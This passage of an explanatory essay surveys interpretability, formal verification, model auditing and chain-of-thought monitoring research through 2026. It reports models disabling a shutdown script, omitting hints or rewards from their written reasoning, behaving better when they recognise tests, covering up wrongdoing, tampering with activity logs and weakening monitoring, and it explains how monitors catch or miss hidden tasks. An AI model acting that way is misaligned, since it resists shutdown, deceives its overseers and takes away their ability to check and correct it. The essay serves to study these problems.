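Dalrymple has worked on the idea at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder that set aside £59 million for its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme aimed to use AI to help experts build the world models and proofs, and to test the results in areas such as managing an electricity grid. These are sensible places to start because engineers already have good mathematical models of them. In 2026, no frontier language model has a guarantee of this kind for its general behaviour.

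Some of the work that legibility requires has become much easier since 2024. Dalrymple and colleagues planned to train AI systems to translate ordinary mathematics into formal statements and prove them, using feedback from a proof checker. They described the systems that existed then as early examples that needed improvement. By late 2026, AI systems were writing long, computer-checked proofs of new mathematics and translating very large programs from one programming language to another. This makes software much easier to verify, and it may let companies replace some opaque components with ordinary code that comes with a proof.

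A proof checker does less to reduce the work of building the world model and the specification. It can confirm that a conclusion follows from a model of disease, but not that the model is right. Dai's example of cryptographers whose security proofs relied on false assumptions applies here too. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI only for a limited period, watching for signs that the world model is wrong, and handing control to a simpler backup system if any appear. These precautions also reduce performance, because the AI would have to stop whenever it met a situation the model didn't cover, while a less cautious competitor's AI could carry on.

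## Laboratory attempts to understand trained networks

MIRI planned to understand good reasoning first and then build a system around it. Mechanistic interpretability researchers work in the opposite order. They start with an already trained network and try to work out from its weights and internal activity how it computes its outputs. If they succeeded completely, the dominance of deep learning would matter much less, because people could make an opaque system transparent after training it.

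Researchers have been looking inside neural networks since at least the 1980s. Olah, an adviser in Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI, contributed a lot to the modern field. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recounts that Olah and colleagues proposed in 2020 that networks consist of features, which are concepts a person can recognise, connected by circuits that a person can follow.

We can judge progress in understanding trained networks by Soares and Fallenstein's standard, which requires knowing precisely both what problem a system solves and why we can expect the system to solve it.

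### A network that adds on a circle

The most complete success has been in understanding a tiny network that does modular addition, which is addition on a dial. If the dial has 113 numbers, 55 + 71 = 126 goes once past the top and lands on 13. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the networks behind language models, on sums like this. They never gave it the rules of addition, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains. At first the network memorised its training examples, getting all of them right and most new sums wrong. Much later in training, it quite suddenly became good at new sums, a change researchers call grokking.

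Nanda and colleagues found that the network had learned to use trigonometry. It represents each number *a* as an angle, 2π*ka*/113, for a few values of *k*. It then combines the angles for the two inputs with identities such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. The score for each possible answer *c* is the sum of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113) over the values of *k*, and every term in the sum equals 1 when *c* is right.

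One value of *k* would hardly be enough, as we can see from the scores for 55 + 71 with two values picked for illustration:

| Candidate answer | *k* = 1 | *k* = 35 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 14 | 0.998 | −0.367 | 0.632 |
| 16 | 0.986 | 0.903 | 1.889 |
| 55 | −0.692 | 0.998 | 0.306 |

The network could barely distinguish 13 from 14 using only *k* = 1, or 13 from 55 using only *k* = 35. Using both separates all three numbers, and adding more values of *k* would also lower the score for 16.

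To check the explanation, Nanda and colleagues deleted parts of the network's calculation. They measured how well the network did with only the important waves left, and how badly it did without them. Both measures changed steadily before the sudden improvement on new sums. The general method had been forming while ordinary tests showed no sign of it, and accuracy jumped once the network cleared away its memorised answers. As with Fermi's uranium pile, someone who knew what to measure could see the threshold coming.

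This network meets both parts of the standard. People know exactly what problem it solves, and a line of trigonometry explains why the method works. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), there is strong evidence that the algorithm is completely understandable. But the researchers didn't have to work out the problem from the network, since they had chosen it themselves. The explanation also doesn't automatically apply to other networks. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) cites work by Zhong and colleagues showing that transformers trained on modular addition may learn this "Clock" algorithm or a different one, called "Pizza".

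### Why single neurons mix concepts

Nobody can list in advance all the problems that a language model has learned to solve, so researchers first need to find the pieces it computes with. Individual neurons are poor candidates because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing each concept as a pattern across many neurons. This works as long as only a few concepts are present at once.

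A network with two neurons might represent three concepts, with legal text producing the pattern (1, 0), French producing (0, 1), and cooking producing (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron would then respond to both law and cooking, so a researcher couldn't tell which was present by looking at that neuron alone.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to undo the mixing. It learns a long list of patterns **d**ᵢ, and for each set of activations **x** (the numbers that the neurons produce on a particular input) it estimates how strongly each pattern is present. These strengths, *f*ᵢ, can't be negative. Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

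loss = ‖**x** − Σ *f*ᵢ**d**ᵢ‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

The first term measures how badly the patterns reproduce the activations. The second is a penalty proportional to the patterns' total strength, which pushes the autoencoder to use few active patterns, and λ sets the size of that penalty.

Suppose the two neurons have the values 3 and 4. This could be 3 units of law and 4 of French, or 5 units of cooking. Both reproduce the activations perfectly, but with λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.7 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so the autoencoder's output is cooking. The output will be slightly less than 5 units, because at 4.95 the reduction in the penalty outweighs the small error. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) proposed a design meant to avoid side effects of the penalty.

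A more serious problem is that the loss doesn't measure whether the text is actually about cooking, so the autoencoder could mislabel a French contract without being penalised. Larger autoencoders also tend to split a broad concept into many narrow ones, so the concepts they find depend partly on how many the researcher asked for.

### Tracing a computation in a production model

A list of a model's concepts doesn't explain how the model uses them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., March 2025) traced some of the computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic was selling at the time.

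Researchers built a replacement model, in which 30 million features stand in for the neurons in the original model's processing layers. For each prompt, they copied the way the original model moved information between words and added correction terms for whatever the features failed to reproduce. They could then calculate how much each active feature contributed to every later one. They pruned the resulting attribution graph to its most important connections and grouped related features by hand.

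One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The model also uses a more direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside this two-step reasoning.

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues had to test it on the real model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model gave the capitals of other states. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento". The changed answers are the best evidence, because the method guarantees some of the changes inside the model whether or not the explanation is right.

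In another test, the model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and whose second ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different second line that led naturally to "habit". They found planned words like this in about half of the poems they examined.

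Choosing words that lead to a planned rhyme is a very modest case of what Taylor expected to happen inside subsystems. Nobody had programmed the model to plan its rhymes, but researchers found the plan and changed it. That is a better result than people might have feared from Taylor's argument, at least for a plan one line long.

The published cases, however, are successes. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Effort wasn't the main obstacle, since a trained person could often see the key steps in a graph within ten minutes and the overall picture in an hour or two. One limit of the method is that it can't explain how information moves between words, because it takes that movement as given.

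They warned that finding nothing wrong with a model would be only modest evidence that it was safe. To use two invented figures, if there were a 10% chance that a model had a dangerous goal, and a search would find such a goal a quarter of the time, finding nothing would reduce the chance only to 7.7%.

### A practical test for sparse autoencoders

Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts, so it is hard to tell whether an autoencoder has found them. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried an indirect check, reasoning that if the features are real, they should help with a task that people already want done.

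The chosen task was detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion weights. Some of the harmful requests used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Some of the harmless ones contained alarming text but only asked, for instance, how many words were in it. There were 4,046 examples for training and 3,850 for a harder test, which used different datasets and unfamiliar ways of disguising requests.

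The rival method was a linear probe, about the simplest detector possible. It multiplies each activation by a number learned from labelled examples, adds up the results, and classifies the request as harmful if the total is high enough. Smith and colleagues expected a detector using a few meaningful features to work better on harmful requests disguised in unfamiliar ways, since it would be less likely to fit coincidental patterns in the training examples.

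The linear probe was nearly perfect even on the harder test. No single autoencoder feature could fit the training examples. About 20 together could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar disguises. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when given the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, so the autoencoder was apparently discarding relevant information.

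The features did help the team notice that the harmful and harmless examples were formatted differently, so a detector might have told them apart by their formatting instead of their content. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods were about as good for this sort of debugging too.

A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain information about harmful intent, but not how the model computes this or whether it uses the information. The result counts against sparse autoencoders as a tool, and it also shows that people can monitor a model quite well for one property while understanding very little about how the model works.

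### The pragmatic turn

DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, then decided that it had measured its progress badly. It had been improving the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity without knowing how small the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful. At the end of 2025, the team gave up complete reverse-engineering as its goal in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Nanda (2025) presented the change to other researchers in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

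Under the new approach, researchers pick a problem that matters for making AGI safe, find a measurable task on today's models that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. In one of the team's examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve mathematics problems on a computer and would be shut down if it asked for the next problem too early. It sometimes disabled the shutdown program, even after instructions to allow shutdown. The team was able to explain this by reading the model's written reasoning, without examining its activations. They found that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When the prompt made clear that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

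Nanda also told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead, and that he saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AIs are thinking. His view carries some weight because he is the person best known for the modular addition result.

In the comments on the DeepMind team's announcement, Ngo objected that researchers who must justify their work by its expected use will miss the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. Ngo thought that MIRI and Christiano had at least known what progress on understanding intelligence would look like, and worried that younger researchers would give up on this without trying. Another reader replied that most progress is incremental, and that many people think incremental work can substantially reduce the danger. The team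 agreed that part of the field should keep doing basic science, but thought that curiosity already attracted more researchers to it than its value justified.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects more sharply that interpretability takes a lot of resources and, on a practical task, competes with methods that don't require any understanding of the model. It argues that the work that survives will therefore be whatever improved the score, whether or not it explained the model. This fairly describes the harmful-request test, where the winning method explained almost nothing. But the ambitious researchers also need a way to tell when an attractive explanation is false, and for several years the autoencoder researchers didn't have a good one.

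### Taking the weights apart

The ambitious programme continued in April 2026, when Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues decomposed all 67 million weights of a small four-layer language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Autoencoders describe the activity that passes through a network, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues wanted to describe the weights themselves, which an engineer would need to understand to repair the network.

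The method splits each table of weights into very simple tables, called subcomponents, that add up to the original. For each input, it also estimates which subcomponents matter. If the others are irrelevant, switching off any combination of them should not change the output. During training, an adversary therefore searches for the combination that changes the output most, and the method adjusts the split to reduce that change.

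The network used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents whether the researchers allowed half or four times their usual number. Methods based on activations used nearly as many components as they were allowed, so the stable count is good evidence that the subcomponents are part of the network rather than artifacts of the method. Some are easy to interpret. One responds to forms of the verb "to be" and another to the word "it", and together they detect phrases such as "it is". In the layer the researchers examined most closely, every subcomponent is spread across multiple attention heads, the units that researchers had usually studied. That may help explain why this part of a network had been so hard to trace.

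The account loses a lot when it has to stand alone. The researchers expressed the loss as the point in the original model's training at which it performed equally well:

| What remains | Prediction error | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| A random part of the supposedly irrelevant ones removed | 2.84 | 27% |
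| Only those judged relevant at all to each input | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those judged fairly important | 3.02 | 8% |

When the error rises from 2.71 to 2.94, the typical probability the model gives the correct next word falls from about 6.7% to 5.3%. Even a drop this small could matter, because a model learns its subtler abilities in the last stages of training, and those may be the ones people most need to understand. By comparison, an earlier attempt to replace just one layer of GPT-4 with an autoencoder of 16 million features recovered about 10%.

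The split also held up only against a weak adversary. An adversary could noticeably change the model's predictions after 20 search steps and wreck them after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect resistance isn't necessarily desirable, but with failures this large, some of the "irrelevant" parts evidently do matter in some combinations.

### Turning activations into sentences

Other researchers have tried to get readable descriptions out of the largest models without finding the mechanism. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained two copies of a Claude model together in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy receives a set of activations and writes a few paragraphs about them. The other reads only those paragraphs and tries to reconstruct the activations. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction.

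The pairs began with scores of about 0.3 to 0.4 and reached 0.6 to 0.8, on a scale where 0 means always guessing the average and 1 is perfect. The training didn't require the text to be true or even to mean what it appears to mean, so the two copies could have invented a private code. To check for this, the researchers shuffled the text, paraphrased it and translated it into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the text's ordinary meaning.

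The descriptions still contain many false statements. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific ones, as were claims that recurred over several words.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions by editing them. They repeated the rhyme experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, in the description, and converted the difference back into activations. About half the time, the poem then ended with "mouse" or "house". In another test, the model had to give a random odd number, but its instructions revealed that even numbers earned a reward. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, it gave odd numbers much more often,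 although the edit didn't mention any particular number.

In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* described a cheaper way to read activations. It starts from the question of how a tiny change to the activations at one layer would affect the words the model is about to produce, now or later. Averaging the answer over 1,000 prompts gives a single table of numbers for each layer:

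*J* = average of ∂(final activations)/∂(activations at this layer)

Multiplying the current activations by *J* and then applying the model's last step gives a ranked list of words the model is disposed to output. While one model counted to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. For a model trained to write malicious code, the list included "secretly" and "trick".

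Suppressing these word-like activations left a model able to write fluently but made it struggle with complicated reasoning that it did not write out. This is encouraging because it suggests that some of the reasoning people most want to see passes through a part of the model they can read. But the method detects only concepts that are single words or pieces of words, its results are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and most of the model's features lie outside the readable part.

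### Looking for a planted objective

A harder test of these tools is whether they help someone find a problem they don't already know about. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game, in which they trained a model to have a hidden objective and other researchers tried to discover it. The objective was to give answers that fit the biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. When Lindsey and colleagues traced this model's computations, they found that features for those biases were active in every conversation, even those unrelated to the biases.

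Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later had AI agents investigate the same model on their own. The agents found the root cause more often when they could read descriptions of the model's activations, and they sometimes found it without access to the training data that had caused the problem.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader comparison in *AuditBench*. They made 56 versions of an open model with 70 billion weights. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty or flattery of the user, and was trained not to confess it. An AI agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It could submit up to ten guesses per investigation, and succeeded if any was right.

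With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded about 37% of the time. The best tools raised this to just over 50% by using a second model to write many varied prompts, without looking inside the model under study. Tools that read the model's internals gave mixed results and helped mostly with the easier targets, with some striking exceptions. For one group of versions that subtly opposed AI regulation, the agent never found the behaviour through conversation but found it 88% of the time with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

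Part of the trouble was that the agent often tried a useful tool a few times and then went back to chatting, or couldn't tell a real clue from noise. Better investigators might get more out of the same internal readings, though they may not need them when a model makes little effort to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person using automated tests of behaviour correctly sorted three saboteurs from two harmless models within two hours. Internal readings should matter most for a model that behaves well whenever somebody is watching, which is also the hardest kind to make deliberately for an experiment.

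### How much of a network meets the standard

Apart from the adding machine, no network here comes close to meeting both parts of Soares and Fallenstein's standard.

| System | Is the problem known precisely? | Is the reason it works known precisely? | How much of the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition network | Yes | Yes | Nearly all of one layer |
| Language model with 67 million weights | For a few behaviours | Partly | All the weights split up, few of them explained |
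| Claude 3.5 Haiku | For some individual prompts | Roughly | A small fraction, on about a quarter of prompts |
| Claude Opus 4.6, read in sentences | No | No | Themes from one layer at a time |

Interpretability has done better on the second part, and this is likely to continue. Researchers can find that a model reaches the answer "Austin" through an intermediate step, Texas, and predict what it will answer if they replace Texas with California. But that explains one answer, whereas Shannon's account of chess covers every position. The first part is the question of what abstract problem a general reasoner is supposed to solve, which looking inside a network can't answer. It would show how the network weighs evidence, for instance, but people would still need something like a theory of logical uncertainty to judge whether the network does this well.

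People at MIRI have doubted that even the second part will come in time. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky argued that nobody knew what was going on inside large networks, and that finding out wouldn't be enough. Learning that a moderately powerful system is planning to kill you, he argued, doesn't tell you how to build a very powerful one that isn't. He also warned against training a model until a detector stops finding bad thoughts, because this partly selects for bad thoughts that the detector misses.

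Later work answers some of this. Researchers can now get readings from a frontier model before its release, so even shallow readings may come early enough to be useful. The July 2026 research also found a way to change what a model represents without training against the detector. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. It then behaved better in uninterrupted conversations, and words such as "honest" appeared in its readings. Removing those representations mostly undid the improvement.

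Yudkowsky's point about repair is harder to answer. A better detector would only let the careful team that Soares imagined find out sooner that its system was misaligned. To fix the system, the team would have to know which parts to change and what else the change would affect. Bushnaq and colleagues rewrote part of their model by hand, and its predictions of emotions changed as they expected, but GPT-3 was already about 2,600 times larger.

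## What can be read in deployed models

Developers have begun to look inside their models before releasing them to users, though nobody can yet repair a large model by rewriting its weights. They also read the reasoning that these models write out before answering.

### Looking inside a model before its release

When a company releases a model, it often publishes a system card, a report on how it tested the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes what Anthropic believed was the first audit of a frontier language model's internals before release. The model had done suspiciously well on one set of ordinary tests, which put it in 100 invented situations that tempted it to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. It never did, but in more than 80 of them it wrote that the situation looked like a test.

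To find out whether the good behaviour depended on this, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model and compared an early version with the finished one. Features for fake or fictional content were among those that had strengthened most on tests of misbehaviour. The researchers then suppressed these features, and other patterns related to tests, one at a time. The model now misbehaved in up to 8–9% of the situations, depending on the pattern, though usually in 5% or fewer. When they disturbed the model just as strongly using random features, it never misbehaved, so general damage doesn't explain the result.

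Some of the good behaviour therefore depended on recognising the test, but probably not most of it. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the same situations with nothing suppressed. In another set of tests, about financial crime, suppression made no difference. Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to fool anyone, and suggested that recognising a test might remind it of its principles. Soares and Fallenstein feared something much worse, an agent that passes its tests until it has a decisive advantage. The practical problem is similar, though, because testers may see better behaviour than users will.

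The audit doesn't seem to have affected the release. Anthropic explained its choice of safeguards by citing tests of dangerous capabilities, such as whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The audit was more useful as a check on Anthropic's other tests. Anthropic concluded that those tests needed to be more realistic, and recommended that audits like this become standard in safety testing for frontier models.

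Anthropic used sparse autoencoders, attribution graphs and activation oracles on Claude Opus 4.6, and published further analyses of Claude Mythos Preview's internals in April 2026. According to *Section 4b* of an outside reader's notes on the Mythos card, an automated system sampled the model's work during training and watched for features related to deception, cheating and distress. *White-Box Interpretability*, another part of the notes, describes two episodes in which early versions of the model covered up wrongdoing while features for concealment and manipulation were active. In about 6.5% of the turns in Anthropic's audits, internal readings suggested that the model thought it was in a safety test but did not write this in its text.

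By November 2026 the readings covered whole conversations. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an AI investigator examined each audit with interpretability tools, and an AI judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the audits scored that high, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimated how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell how much to discount the good results. This is a fair complaint, because Anthropic had made such an estimate for Sonnet 4.5 a year earlier. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* adds that Anthropic's AI evaluators come largely from the same family as the models they evaluate, so their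 agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

### Reasoning that has to pass through text

Safety assessments, at least at OpenAI, rely more on a model's written reasoning than on readings of its internals. *Astra is hard to monitor* points out that key evidence for the alignment of GPT-6 Astra came from reading its chain of thought, the text the model wrote while it worked.

A language model's written reasoning can be informative because the model needs it to solve problems that take many steps. A network with a fixed number of layers can do only a fixed number of steps in a row before it produces the next piece of text. To reason for longer, it has to write something down and read it back. If a network can do ten steps in a row and a problem requires 50, it must write down intermediate results at least four times. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) concludes that a model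 with little capacity for unwritten reasoning can't do a dangerous task that requires many successive steps without using text to reason about it.

In Jessica Taylor's terms, the reasoning is still in a subsystem, but the subsystem has to write some of its intermediate results at the top level and use them in later steps. Nobody designed language models this way to make them transparent. Designers don't understand how the subsystem works, but they can read these results, which are mostly in ordinary language because the model learned to write from people.

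Anthropic's tests of Sonnet 4.5 show how much reading a model's reasoning can help a monitor. The researchers told the model to do a long task and secretly do a harmful one, while another model watched for anything suspicious. When the monitor could read the reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 1.5% of the time, and Anthropic attributed even those cases to mistakes by the monitor. When the monitor couldn't read it, the model succeeded 43% of the time. The reasoning therefore contained a lot of information that the model's actions did not. But the model was only following instructions and had no goal of its own, so the test doesn't show what a model with a real secret would write.

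### Whether the text is true

A model's explanation of itself can be wrong. When Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, they found one pathway that estimated the sum and another that computed the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Developers usually reward a model for a correct answer, so a false account of the method can lead to the same reward as a true one.

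*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes legibility, which is whether a person can follow the model's written reasoning, from coverage, which is whether the text includes all the reasoning the model needed for its answer. Both are easy to confuse with faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects the reasoning the model used. A clear, complete proof would be legible and have good coverage, but it would be unfaithful if the model had copied the answer and written the proof afterwards.

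Faithfulness is hard to measure because researchers usually don't know what the model really did. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic addressed this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by giving models a known reason to change their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions twice, once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, and the researchers corrected for switches that would have happened by chance. They then checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint.

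Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful explanations tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so the models weren't leaving it out just to be brief. Rewarding correct answers in further training made Claude more faithful at first, but its faithfulness levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

These figures are weaker evidence against monitoring than they seem. A model can use a hint without long reasoning, so it doesn't need to write the hint down, but the test of Sonnet 4.5 suggests that a plan that takes hundreds of steps does require written reasoning. That reasoning can reveal a complicated plan even if it leaves out most of the small influences on an answer.

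Monitorability is a more practical measure. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines it in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* scores it by multiplying the share of bad cases that a monitor catches by the share of good cases that it lets through. A monitor that catches 80% of the bad cases and lets through 90% of the good ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, because it lets through none of the good cases.

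### The decline in 2026

In July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* described written reasoning as a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. The paper warned that as developers trained models less on human writing and more by trial and error, the reasoning might drift away from language that people can follow. Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good could also make the reasoning less faithful. Even rewards for the final answer could affect it, since largely the same weights produce both. To keep the reasoning faithful, OpenAI tries not to grade it during reinforcement learning. It has accidentally graded the reasoning of a few models, and found no clear reduction in monitorability.

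By December 2026 the decline was measurable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on the institute's pre-release tests of models. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Jordan Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected in May.

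The clearest result is that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No earlier model in the tests had got beyond problems that would take such a student about six minutes, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

That is nearly a sevenfold increase. Two more increases of that size would raise the limit to about 30 hours of a student's work, though one increase doesn't establish a trend. At 40 minutes, a model can do a fair amount of planning that doesn't appear in its text. Agents also do jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and those still mostly require written reasoning.

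AISI also found that recent models are better at controlling what their written reasoning contains when researchers tell them to, although this is still hard for them to sustain over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI had earlier found that its reasoning models had difficulty doing this. In simulated tests where a monitor saw only a model's actions, recent models evaded detection more often than earlier ones. The models were following instructions in all of these tests, so the results show what they can do but not how often they do it in ordinary use.

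The developers' own reports are consistent with AISI's. Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than its predecessors, and OpenAI reported a substantial decrease for GPT-6 Astra. As 凤凰网 also reports, OpenAI's agents had tried to tamper with records of their own activity and to weaken the monitoring of OpenAI's internal work. In those cases the agents' written reasoning remained transparent, and the evaluation group METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with that reasoning. In 2017, Dewey expected informative early failures of this kind. The decline in monitorability is worrying because people understood these failures partly by reading the agents' reasoning.

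Some of the decline comes from the same improvements that make models more capable. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied how OpenAI's training affects models' ability to reason without writing their reasoning down and their ability to control what the written reasoning contains. Models got better at reasoning without writing as their perplexity fell, and some changes to the architecture had a similar effect. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, aims to reduce this number. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over their written reasoning.

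Wang and colleagues call these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up. If they are right, this kind of transparency has a competitiveness problem too, because a developer who preserved it by leaving a model worse at predicting text would be selling a worse model. Architecture is easier to control, and *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* proposes that companies track roughly how many steps in a row their models can do without writing anything. According to the paper, mechanistic interpretability probably won't be ready to replace written reasoning soon.

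AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. But it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

### Observation and experiment

Shortly before releasing Sonnet 4.5, researchers at Anthropic noticed that it behaved better in tests, which nobody there had trained it to do. They then found part of the cause inside the model. In *AuditBench*, by contrast, researchers chose the 14 hidden behaviours, so the benchmark could only include problems that somebody had already thought of.

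Released models also handle far more requests than any laboratory can test. A failure that occurs once in a million requests has about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 tests, but it will happen about 100 times in 100 million requests. Developers learn about such failures only if somebody notices them, which is one reason the monitoring matters. The 100 invented situations also leave a lot of room for doubt, because a model that misbehaved in 3% of such situations would have about a 5% chance of getting through all 100 without misbehaving.

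But when auditors find nothing wrong with a released model, they can't check that result against a known answer. The teams that investigated the planted objectives could count how many they had missed, but Anthropic can't do that with Sonnet 4.5 because nobody has a list of its real faults. Chen and colleagues could measure faithfulness only because they had planted the hint themselves. When a deployed agent explains why it deleted a file, its users can check whether the explanation is sensible and fits what the agent did next, but they usually have no independent record of the cause.
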